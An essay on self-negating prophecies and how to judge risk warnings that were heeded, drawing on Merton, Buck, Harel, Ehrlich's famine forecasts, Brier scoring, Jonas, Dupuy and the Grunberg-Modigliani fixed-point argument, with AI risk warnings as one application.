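# Self-negating prophecies: how to judge risk warnings that were heeded

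## What a self-negating warning is, and why it is hard to judge

A self-negating warning is a prediction of harm that helps to prevent that harm because people believe it and act on it. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They believe him, fast and mend their ways, and God spares them. A traveller who arrived on the forty-first day would have found the city still standing, but could not have told from that whether the warning had helped to save it or Jonah had made up the threat.

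Modern warnings raise the same problem. Engineers, chemists and epidemiologists have warned of disasters that governments then spent heavily to prevent. When the disasters did not happen, or were milder than predicted, people disagreed about whether the threat had been real. Researchers who now warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may one day face the same argument. A warning counts as heeded if it led people to act against the harm, even if the action was unnecessary or did not work. People usually argue about whether the action was needed and whether it worked.

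### Merton, Popper and the homing missile

The sociologist Robert K. Merton discussed such predictions in general terms in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action, and named them "suicidal" prophecies in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Most of the 1948 essay is about the opposite case. In Merton's imagined example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a solvent bank is insolvent, and the bank fails because depositors queue to withdraw their money. Merton describes the "suicidal prophecy" only in a footnote, as one that changes behaviour so much, compared with what people would otherwise have done, that it "fails to be borne out".

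Merton wrote that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right". With a suicidal prophecy, the course of events makes a sound forecaster look foolish. The more awkward problem is that it also gives a bad forecaster an excuse, since he can claim that his warning prevented the harm.

The philosopher Karl Popper used the phrase "Oedipus effect" in 1957, naming it after the oracle whose prophecy set off the events that fulfilled it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists the phrase as a new name for Merton's idea, though Popper meant any influence of a prediction on the event it concerns, including one that prevents the event. For a time he thought the effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he later gave up that view because he decided that expectations play a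 part in biology too. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies the effect created in his work.

Merton had made the same distinction. He pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, and he took the phenomenon to be peculiar to human affairs. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed in 1956, as Harel (2026) recounts in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. Grünbaum gave the example of a computer that predicts a homing missile will miss, sends it new instructions, and so makes its own prediction false. He asked how this differs in principle from an economist's forecast that leads wheat growers to change their planting. The philosopher Roger Buck answered in 1963 that the missile obeys orders while the growers act on a belief. Grünbaum replied that he had been criticizing Merton's account, not Buck's,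 and Buck concluded that they were "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other".

In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), Grünbaum praised Buck for showing how social scientists can cope with "spurious disconfirmation". This happens when a prediction fails because people reacted to it, so the failure is not evidence against the theory behind it.

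Warnings about nature, including those about ozone and viruses, can defeat themselves. Harel shows this with an invented case. A physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth in a hundred days, and is right that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the prediction and invents a technology that can. The prediction causes its own failure even though it is based on physics. Merton's example of a comet seemed different because nobody in 1948 could do anything about a comet.

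### Buck's four conditions

Buck called predictions of this kind reflexive, meaning roughly that they have some causal effect on the state of affairs they describe. In his example, an agricultural economist forecasts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast and believe it, and so many of them switch land to other uses that the oversupply never happens and the price may even rise a bit.

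On Buck's definition, which Harel quotes in full, a prediction is reflexive if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It would have had a different truth-value if its dissemination status (public or private) had been different.
2. The status it actually had was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if it had reached them.
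4. Something about its dissemination, or about the effects of that, was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the predictor, to whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or to those who hear it called so.

The wheat forecast passes this test. If the economist had not published it, the growers would have planted as before and the price would have dropped. The growers learned of the coming glut from the forecast and believed it, and the economist had not considered that they would read it.

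Condition 4 looks odd when applied to warnings, because a health officer who warns of an epidemic wants and expects the public to respond, and so is not surprised when it does. Buck's wording still allows for this case, because the audience may be surprised instead. Audiences often are when a warning is heeded, and the people most surprised to hear that it prevented the disaster are those who had dismissed it as a false alarm.

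The belief requirement in conditions 2 and 3 is worth keeping. Some later philosophers dropped it and counted any prediction as reflexive if the way its author spread it helped to make it true or false. Harel objects with the example of a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. The number would have been correct, but editors find the topic fashionable and run stories about the prediction, without believing or disbelieving it. The extra stories make the number wrong. The broader definition counts this prediction as reflexive, even though nobody heeded it.

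Condition 1 is too strict for risk warnings. Matthew Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) requires only that spreading the prediction change the probability of the event. This version fits risk warnings better because most of them are about chances, and a response typically lowers the chance of disaster without removing it.

Condition 1, whether or not it is loosened, is what makes these warnings hard to judge. It concerns a counterfactual, what would have happened if people had acted differently, and nobody can observe what the price of wheat would have been if the economist had kept quiet.

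### Harel's way round the counterfactual

Yotam Harel, a philosopher at Oxford, wants a definition that a working scientist could apply to data. To get one, he separates a theory from the predictions drawn from it. "All ravens are black" is a theory, and "the next raven John will see will be black" is a prediction that follows from it. Buck had refused to state his condition in terms of before and after, because one prediction of one event cannot be true at one time and false at another. Harel agrees, but adds that a theory can yield a true prediction for Sunday and a false one for Monday.

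So Harel calls the theory self-defeating, and only in relation to particular predictions and particular people. Take a theory *T*, a set of agents *A*, and two predictions of the same variable drawn from *T*: *P*₁ for an earlier period and *P*₂ for a later one. Then *T* is self-defeating relative to *P*₁, *P*₂ and *A* if and only if:

1. *P*₁ was true and *P*₂ was false;
2. in the later period, *A* believe that *P*₂ is true;
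3. that belief explains how *A* react;
4. their reaction is causally sufficient to make *P*₂ false.

In the wheat case, the economist first tests the theory in private, and every forecast comes true. Then the economist publishes, the growers believe the theory and plant less, and the next forecast fails. We can't observe what the price would have done had that forecast stayed private, but we can check the theory's record before publication.

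Forecasters can easily say "We were wrong because you listened to us", so Harel's earlier predictions are a useful "sanity check", as he calls it, on that excuse. If the theory was already failing when nobody reacted to it, the excuse is less believable.

It is less of a gain than Harel suggests, though. Suppose a drought ruins the harvest in the same year that the growers cut back. All four of Harel's conditions can still hold: the earlier forecasts were true, the latest was false, the growers believed it and acted on it, and their cutback was enough by itself to keep the price up. But the drought was also enough by itself, so the price would have held even if the economist had said nothing. By Buck's condition 1, then, the forecast was simply wrong, not reflexive. A run of early successes is evidence, often good evidence, about what would have happened without the latest forecast, but it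 doesn't settle the question.

Even that evidence tends to be missing for a one-off disaster. Harel's condition 1 requires an earlier, true prediction of the same variable. A theory about something that has never happened, and may happen only once, has either no such predictions or only uninformative ones such as "no collapse this year", which every sceptic would also have got right.

Harel's own examples show how much depends on the choice of variable. He counts the asteroid as a clear case of self-defeat, which is right if the variable is the asteroid's position, since astronomers can predict and check that every night, but not if it is the number of asteroids that strike Earth in a given year and do great damage. His real-world example, the snow leopard, is weaker. Some decades ago many scientists thought the species was likely to die out soon. Governments and other organisations intervened,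 and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared it no longer endangered. Harel cites no earlier forecasts of snow-leopard numbers that had come true. Conservation may have saved the animal, or the first estimates may have been too gloomy, and without a record of earlier forecasts we cannot use his definition to determine which.

Unlike the leopard warning, the asteroid warning comes with intermediate predictions, which are consequences of its theory that anyone can observe before the disaster or without it. When a disaster can happen only once, a track record has to come from these predictions.

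### Four possible histories, three of them quiet

Simplify for a moment, and suppose that a hazard is either real or not and that people either heed the warning or ignore it.

| | People heeded the warning | People ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The hazard was real** | Quiet, if the response worked | Disaster |
| **The hazard was not real** | Quiet, after needless expense | Quiet |

When people ignore a warning, they find out whether it was true, but if it was, they suffer the harm. When they heed it, no harm follows from a false warning, or from a true one if the response works. The warner then says that the response prevented the harm, and the sceptic says that there was never any danger, but the absence of harm alone can't show which of them is right.

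The table simplifies too much in three ways. A real hazard may have only a one-in-five chance of causing harm, so people who ignore it will usually be unharmed. A response may be useless or only partly effective. And usually some countries or firms act on a warning while others, exposed to the same alleged hazard, do little. The ones that do little form a useful comparison group.

People who look back on a quiet outcome tend to settle on the bottom row. This is called the preparedness paradox. Good preparation keeps the harm small, which makes the danger look small in hindsight. *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of the captain of the *Titanic*, whom people blame for hitting the iceberg but would have given little credit for missing it. *The paradox of prevention*, an essay on public health, imagines a television series about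 prevention instead of surgery, in which viewers would tune in next week to find out whether Betty's blood pressure is still down.

The meaning of the phrase "preparedness paradox" has changed. General Omar Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee in 1949 to mean that a country could bankrupt itself paying for defences it needed.

The term "preparedness paradox", as now used, strictly applies only where the danger was real and the preparation reduced it. Someone who tells a sceptic "that's just the preparedness paradox" is therefore assuming what is in dispute. The paradox explains why people might wrongly dismiss a heeded warning, but it is not evidence that any particular warning was sound.

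People often confuse self-negating warnings with the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose observed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose that 1,000 people each run a 10% risk and 100,000 people each run a 1% risk. The first group will produce about 100 cases and the second about 1,000. A measure that protects everyone may therefore prevent a great deal of illness while doing almost nothing for the typical person who puts up with it. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes how a policy can be "brilliant for the population" but of only marginal use to any individual.

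During the Covid-19 pandemic, people confused the two paradoxes. In an interview publicised by Deutscher Präventionstag under the title *Germany's leading coronavirus expert Christian Drosten on the 'prevention paradox'* (2020), the virologist said that the prevention paradox kept him awake at night. He worried that people would doubt the restrictions because the predicted wave of deaths had not come, which is the preparedness paradox. Rose's prevention paradox would remain even if everyone agreed on exactly how much illness a policy had prevented.

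### Three cases and four approaches

Three heeded warnings offer different kinds of evidence about what would have happened without action. Before the year 2000, organisations around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits and might misread the new century. Some did much less than others, so researchers can compare how they fared. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Researchers could test the chemistry itself while governments argued over a ban. In pandemics, epidemiologists have forecast deaths that governments then acted to prevent, and the estimate of what would have happened otherwise comes largely from a model.

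People who appraise such warnings also disagree about which standard to apply. The bluntest is outcome scoring, which counts only whether the forecast event happened. Others judge the warning as a conditional forecast, a statement of what will happen if people do or fail to do some stated thing. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes drop the condition by publishing a figure that already allows for the audience's reaction. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by whether the changes scientists make after a failed prediction lead to new predictions that come true. By that standard, the explanation "we were heeded" has to add something that others can test. People who use Bayesian and causal reasoning ask how probable the lack of harm was if the hazard was real and people responded as they did, and how probable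 it was if there was no hazard. They change their belief only as far as the two probabilities differ.

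## The view that a warning should be judged by what happened

There is a good case for judging a warning by what happened, although people who defend heeded warnings usually treat this as a crude mistake. A scorer needs only the forecast and the event, and anyone can look up both. The same rule applies to a weather service, a central bank and someone predicting the end of the world, so nobody can choose a gentler standard for forecasts they like. The scorer also doesn't have to judge what would have happened without action. That is an advantage because the people who know most about this are often the ones who raised the alarm, and they have a reputation to protect.

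The rule is deliberately harsh. If "you listened to me" were a valid defence, anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen could use it, and the absence of a disaster would never count against a forecaster. People who judge warnings by outcome therefore reject this defence from everyone, and accept that some sound forecasters will be marked wrong. A forecaster who thinks this is unfair can try to publish an unconditional forecast of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani described.

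### Mueller's failed prophets

In September 2026, the political scientist John Mueller used past outcomes to argue against AI warnings. Eight days earlier, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had assured a television presenter that he need not worry about extinction by 2030. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists eminent people from the past century who were sure of disaster. After the First World War, a British prime minister, among many others, declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and could not be avoided, the American ambassador Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee argued that the war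 just finished was not the worst to come. In 1979, Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it."

This is a base-rate argument. A base rate is how often something happens across a class of similar cases, and it gives a starting point for judging a new one. The class here is confident predictions that civilization is about to end. None has come true, so anyone who hears another should start out doubtful. Mueller gives no number and does not discuss how AI works, but he doesn't have to, because his argument is about the forecasters. Well-informed people have repeatedly felt certain of a catastrophe and been wrong, so an AI researcher's certainty may be worth no more than Morgenthau's was.

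Mueller also objects to how the new warnings are worded. Morgenthau's unqualified statement damaged his credibility as the years passed. Mueller calls people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade "more cagey". If humanity survives the decade, he says, they can claim they were 90 percent right.

### Ehrlich's famines

Such lists regularly include famine. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics and starts the series with a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine. The best-known forecast came in *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, who opened the book by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that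 nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

Ehrlich was a little less definite in later chapters, where he allowed that the optimists might be right. In that case, the misery of 1968 would last perhaps another two decades. But he thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists, who expected massive famines by the early 1980s at the latest. He also wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, "if ever".

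The world death rate fell in the 1970s. Famines killed people in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere, but far fewer than the "hundreds of millions" Ehrlich predicted. Before then, tolls above 10 million a decade had been common. They have since dropped to about one to two million a decade, according to a passage from Our World in Data that Human Progress reprints in *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. Even if the toll in the 1970s was five times that, Ehrlich's figure would be at least twenty times too high.

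He was closer to being right about India, at least if his words are taken literally. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug reported in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), that the country was approaching self-sufficiency but had not reached it, because rice had lagged behind wheat. But the wheat harvest had grown from a record 12.3 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, which makes his "if ever" look very bad.

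Could Ehrlich say that the world had listened? What fed India and Pakistan was the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice together with the fertilizer and irrigation they needed. Borlaug gives the dates:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | Mexico's government and the Rockefeller Foundation begin a joint crop research programme |
| 1954 | Breeders begin crossing Mexican wheat with a dwarf Japanese variety |
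| 1963 | India and Pakistan start trials of the dwarf wheats |
| 1965 | The two countries import 600 tons of seed between them for tests on farms |
| 1966 | India imports 18,000 tons |
| 1967 | Pakistan imports 42,000 tons |

Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968. Two months earlier William Gaud, the head of the American foreign aid agency, had reported record harvests in the speech that gave the change its name, *The Green Revolution* (1968). Ehrlich knew about the new seeds and called them a hopeful sign, but said nobody could yet evaluate their potential and warned against treating them as a panacea.

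So the main work came before the warning and cannot have been a response to it. The excuse would fail even if the work had come later, because Ehrlich said that the famines would come whatever crash programmes anyone began, and a successful crash programme refutes that forecast. The remedy he asked for was population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies, so in that sense some governments heeded him. But the world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the famines he predicted haven't come.

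People who gave the warning earlier have a better defence. The geneticist M. S. Swaminathan, who led India's side of the wheat work, recalled in a talk for the World Food Prize that the Green Revolution began in an atmosphere of doom about his country. He cited a book by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, who had sorted hungry countries as if by battlefield triage and put India among those that "can't be saved". Borlaug also said that widespread famine in southern Asia had appeared inevitable only five years before. Gaud said his agency had made agricultural reforms a condition of food aid and loans. Officials in the mid-1960s were plainly afraid of famine and acted on that fear, so general alarm about food may well have been partly self-negating.

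That defence has limits too. The research in Mexico began because Mexico was importing more than half its wheat, and the Paddocks' book appeared in 1967, after India had bought its seed. The Paddocks also wanted aid to go to other countries, so a government that took their advice would have left India to starve.

Ehrlich offered a version of Pascal's wager in his book's last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?". "If I'm right, we will save the world", he wrote, and if not, people will still be better fed, better housed and happier. On those terms the world survives either way, so no outcome could count against him. The wager also assumes that the response does no harm, which people sterilized under population programmes might dispute. Someone who judges warnings by outcomes can set the wager aside and score the prologue, where Ehrlich said what would happen, when, and that nothing could stop it.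 Outcome scoring gives the right verdict on that forecast without any guess about what would have happened without the warning.

### A five per cent chance of wolf

Most warnings are less definite than Ehrlich's. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Kat Woods (2022) rewrites the fable so that the boy is honest. He cries that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, see no wolf and call him an alarmist. The next day he says the same, only some of them come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all.

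The boy's two quiet days were no evidence of a mistake, since a true 5% risk comes to nothing nineteen times in twenty. Responding every time can also be sensible. Katja Grace, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, points out that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. But she still wants to hold alarmists accountable, since anyone could keep excusing failed warnings by saying the probability was small. She proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them numerically.

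The Brier score is the usual tool for judging forecasts by what happened. It is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all the forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose the true risk is 5% in each of many comparable cases, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 1%.

| | Says 5% | Says 1% |
|---|---|---|
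| **Score when nothing happens** (95% of cases) | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| **Score when disaster strikes** (5% of cases) | 0.9025 | 0.9801 |
| **Long-run average** | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |

The better forecaster wins by only 0.0016 per case on average. She falls 0.0024 behind each time nothing happens and gains 0.0776 when disaster strikes, so she looks like the worse forecaster for long stretches. The gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0174 from case to case, roughly eleven times its average. Averaging over *n* cases divides that standard deviation by the square root of *n*. For the average gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the square root of *n* must be 2 × 0.0174 / 0.0016, or about 21.8, which requires about 475 cases. Someone might collect that many for tornadoes or bank failures, but nobody has that many for comparable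 threats to civilization.

The same arithmetic works quickly on a confident forecaster. Someone who says 90% scores 0.81 the first time nothing happens, against 0.0025 for someone who said 5%, and two or three such outcomes leave little doubt about who forecast better. Outcome scoring is therefore a good way to identify overconfident forecasters like Morgenthau or Ehrlich, but it is nearly useless for telling a careful 5% from a complacent 1%. The "90 percent right" forecaster in Mueller's joke has no reason to be triumphant, because saying 10% when nothing happens scores 0.01, slightly worse than the perfect 0 for saying zero.

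More data would not fix the method once people start heeding the warnings. Suppose the 5% forecaster is exactly right about the risk if nobody acts, and people believe her and take precautions that halve it. Disaster now strikes in 2.5% of cases. That is closer to 1% than to 5%, so her rival scores better by an average of 0.0004 per case, even though he understated the original risk fivefold. Thousands more cases would only make this wrong result look more certain.

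### Which warnings go on the list

The base-rate argument has the same weakness, and others. Its result depends on who draws up the list. Mueller picked prophecies that failed, so his list is a fair caution against eminent people's certainty but weak evidence of how often alarms in general come true. A list that included the epidemiologists who warned of a new pandemic before 2020 would look different. Even Mueller's first item is debatable. The prediction counts as a failure because European civilization survived the next war, but that war killed tens of millions of people, so it would be odd to conclude that those who dreaded it had been worrying about nothing.

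The items also overlap, since Grew, Toynbee and Morgenthau all predicted another great war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups the popular fears by hazard, and before AI it lists nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming, most of whose predicted damage lies in the future. If we count these as four hazards, each with a 10% chance of ending civilization, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that none of them did. We would need 29 cases in a row in which civilization survived to reject a 10% risk in each at the usual 5% level. For disasters that would kill everyone, the count would be zero whatever the risk, because nobody would survive to record one.

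Heeded warnings bring the count down further. The Year 2000 problem and the ozone layer both belong on any list of catastrophes that experts predicted and that did not happen, whether or not the repairs and the treaties were the reason. (The economist John Quiggin thinks much of the Year 2000 spending was wasted, but he argues from how little harm came to those who spent little, not from the quiet outcome alone.)

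Mueller comes close to conceding the point. He thinks a newspaper editorial was "essentially right" that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", and offers the peaceful end of the Cold War as an example. If that is why the nuclear forecasts failed, the weapons were dangerous and people restrained them. The record then supports some confidence that people will cope with the next danger if they decide to, but it gives them no reason to think the danger isn't real or to do nothing about it.

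### The next alarm

People who judge warnings by what happened also respond differently to the next one. The clearest figures come from a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, which found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Those alarms really were false, because taking shelter does not stop a tornado. When the response might have prevented the harm, people may mistake a warning that worked for a false alarm and take the next one less seriously.

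The standard case in intelligence studies is Israel in 1973. That spring Egypt moved forces towards the Suez Canal, and Israel's leaders received reports that war might come in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack very unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure. He raised the army's readiness for months, at considerable expense, under an alert called Blue-White. No attack came. In the autumn Egyptian and Syrian forces massed again, and Zeira again judged war unlikely. Israel called up most of its reserves only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before both armies attacked.

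People often tell this as the story of the boy who cried wolf, because the cost of mobilizing in May made everyone reluctant to do it again in October. The May alarm also gave Zeira's judgement more weight in October, since he had said there would be no war and, judged by the outcome, was right. The political scientist Michael Handel, who wrote about the surprise in the 1970s, saw a general danger that the better an agency's record is, the less anyone questions it. He also described the problem of judging May as a self-negating prophecy, since Israel's mobilization may itself have led Egypt to put off an attack. President Sadat of Egypt later said that he had been bluffing in May to mislead the Israelis. Historians have not settled whether that was the whole truth or whether he had seriously considered attacking that spring and then postponed it.

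Most historians accept that the May alert contributed to the surprise, but few make it the main cause. They put more weight on Israeli military intelligence's belief, held since well before May, that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Uri Bar-Joseph, who has written one of the most detailed accounts, also blames Zeira for misleading his superiors about what intelligence he was collecting. The absence of war in May probably strengthened military intelligence's belief, but Zeira already held it and might well have given the same advice in October without the May alert.

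## The view that a warning is a conditional claim

Many people who give warnings mean that something will happen unless the listener changes course, but outcome scoring treats a warning as an unconditional prediction. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who warns a student that they are likely to fail an important test. The student studies harder and passes, so the prediction turns out wrong, and the next student may be slower to listen. But the teacher presumably meant "you will fail if you carry on like this", and the pass doesn't contradict that, because the student changed course.

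On this view a heeded warning is a conditional forecast whose "if" never came true. The quiet outcome leaves it unrefuted.

### Popper on prophecy and prediction

Popper distinguished "unconditional scientific prophecies", such as "the dam will burst", from "conditional scientific predictions", such as "if the water rises another metre, the dam will burst". He thought natural scientists mostly make the conditional kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. An engineer can work out what load would bring down a bridge without predicting whether anyone will drive that load across it.

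Astronomers do make unconditional predictions, or prophecies, such as the date of the next eclipse. Popper explained that they derive conditional predictions from physical laws and combine them with a statement that the conditions hold. Over long periods this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is one, but modern society, he wrote, is surely not. He was attacking Marx and others who believed that history follows laws from which they could foretell its course. He also argued that history depends partly on future discoveries, which nobody can know today.

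Both arguments also apply to disasters that people can influence. A chemist may know a lot about what a gas will do at a given concentration but very little about what governments will do. Someone who judges the chemist's warning by its outcome is testing both kinds of knowledge at once, and so may fault the chemist for not foreseeing a treaty.

The defence is open only to people who left room for the condition before the event. Ehrlich didn't, because he said the famines would come despite any crash programme. Jonah is a harder case. In the biblical story he announces that Nineveh will fall, with no "unless". The king of Nineveh guesses that God might relent, and Jonah is furious when God does.

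### Jonas and Dupuy

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral version of the conditional view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). He thought it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly.

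Jonas believed that modern technology had increased people's power to change the world faster than their power to foresee the results. He therefore recommended a "heuristics of fear". He thought people should picture the distant harm that a new technology might do, vividly enough to be frightened by it, and should give prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of hope. He based this on the rule that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

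He was right that it is unfair to mock people merely because a harm they worked to prevent did not happen. But that is a point about how to treat people, and their forecast may still have been poor.

Jonas also valued prophecies for their effect, which makes them harder to use as evidence. He wrote that an ecological crisis might call for tyranny and a "noble lie". Dinneen argues in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014) that those remarks were an exercise in the heuristics of fear, meant to get people to change willingly before someone forced them to. If so, readers have to ask whether Jonas expected each of his dark predictions to come true or only wanted it to change how people acted.

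The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy drew heavily on Jonas but doubted that a conditional warning would make anyone act. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people can know that a catastrophe is likely and still not believe in it. When they hear that it will come only if they fail to act, they treat it as a mere possibility and carry on as before. His remedy, usually translated as "enlightened doomsaying", is to treat the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and decide what to do on that basis.

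Dupuy illustrates this with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of warning people who ignore him, puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that he is grieving for those who will die in tomorrow's flood. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the mourning may turn out to be false.

Dupuy saw that if the carpenter can save everyone, their deaths were never fixed, and anyone who expects him to succeed has no reason to mourn. His solution was to keep a small chance of failure, so that people avoid the catastrophe "barring an accident". He thought nuclear deterrence works this way, because both sides know an accident could start the war that neither wants.

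His objection is partly a claim about psychology, and he supports it with more philosophy than evidence. People insure their houses and vaccinate their children against harms they know are avoidable, and certain doom could equally make them give up. The remedy also causes a problem when someone judges the warning afterwards, because a warner who leaves out the "if" can't appeal to it later.

### A public forecast that stays true

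Dupuy was looking for a forecast that people could keep believing while they reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani had asked in 1954 under what conditions such a forecast exists, though they were thinking of economic variables such as prices.

Let *x* be the published forecast and *R*(*x*) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if *x* = *R*(*x*). Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such forecast exists if three assumptions hold:

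1. The outcome has a lower limit *k* and an upper limit *K*, both finite.
2. *R*(*x*) has a definite value for every forecast between those limits.
3. *R* is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a simpler argument works for a single variable. The difference *R*(*x*) − *x* is zero or positive when the forecast is *k*, because the outcome can't be lower than *k*. It is zero or negative when the forecast is *K*, because the outcome can't be higher than *K*. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero for at least one forecast from *k* to *K*, and that forecast is true.

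Finding that forecast requires knowing *R*. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that anyone who can make a perfect private forecast must understand how people form expectations and act on them, and so can work out how people will respond to a published one. An epidemiologist facing a new virus is unlikely to have that understanding.

Suppose an epidemiologist knows how people will respond to a forecast. With no warning, 500,000 people will die. If she publicly forecasts *x* deaths, people will take precautions and the toll will be 500,000 − 0.8*x*. The forecast will be correct only if *x* = 500,000 − 0.8*x*, which makes *x* about 278,000.

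| Published forecast | Deaths | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 too low |
| 100,000 | 420,000 | 320,000 too low |
| About 278,000 | About 278,000 | None |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 too high |

An outcome scorer would give full marks to the forecast of 278,000 deaths and very poor marks to the forecast of 500,000. But about 178,000 more people die after the accurate forecast than after the inaccurate one. An epidemiologist who wanted a good record would therefore have a reason to publish the forecast that leads to more deaths.

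The conflict goes away if she publishes a conditional forecast instead. "If nobody takes precautions, 500,000 people will die" is true whatever happens next. If people respond to it as they would to the number alone, only 100,000 die. This is perhaps the best reason to make warnings conditional, but it depends on people reacting just as strongly when they hear the "if", which Dupuy doubted.

If saving lives were all that mattered, she could do better by exaggerating. On the same formula, a forecast of 625,000 would reduce deaths to zero. But that forecast would be false even as a conditional claim, and people might find out. If they then responded half as strongly in the next epidemic, so that 0.8 became 0.4, 300,000 people would die after an honest forecast of 500,000, instead of 100,000.

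### When no public forecast can be true

Harel accepts the proof and questions its assumptions. He sorts people's reactions to a forecast into three kinds.

| Reaction | Can the forecaster predict it? | Do people want the forecast to fail? | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | Yes | No | Continuity, in many cases |
| **Strong** | No | No | Definability: nobody can say what *R*(*x*) is |
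| **Vicious** | Sometimes | Yes | Continuity if predictable, definability if not |

Harel's examples of weak reactions come from elections and prices. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, so it can't vary continuously. Shoppers who will pay $39.99 may refuse to pay $40, so demand drops abruptly at $40.

The election example proves less than it seems to. Deaths come in whole numbers too, but in the epidemic above a forecast of 277,778 would be wrong by less than one death. A jump in how people respond causes much larger errors. Suppose a government imposes restrictions only if the forecast is at least 200,000 deaths, and that 50,000 people die with restrictions and 500,000 without. Any forecast below 200,000 leads to 500,000 deaths, and any other forecast leads to 50,000. Every public forecast is then badly wrong, even though the forecaster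 knows exactly how the government will behave.

Strong reactions are creative ones, such as an engineer inventing a way to deflect Harel's asteroid. Nobody could have included the invention in the forecast without having already invented it, which is close to Popper's point about future knowledge. Harel admits that people also invent things without a forecast, so the problem is not unique to public forecasts. But he claims that a frightening forecast can prompt inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

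A vicious reaction is one meant to make the forecaster wrong. Harel models it as a game in which the forecaster publishes a number and someone who controls the outcome then picks a different one, so the forecaster always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani knew about this case but thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and imagines wheat growers who hold back grain to discredit the government economist who sets their price. He suspects that firms cause some real shortages under price controls this way, but concedes that they would hide it and that there are other explanations.

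Someone who wants to prevent a disaster may have nothing against the forecaster. But a health minister who always tries to achieve a better outcome than the one forecast, and has the means to do so, will make the forecasts wrong as reliably as someone who wants to discredit the forecaster.

Economists had found a problem with the theorem much earlier. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. So people who judge warnings by outcomes can't always tell a forecaster to allow for the public's reaction and publish the corrected figure, because sometimes no such figure exists.

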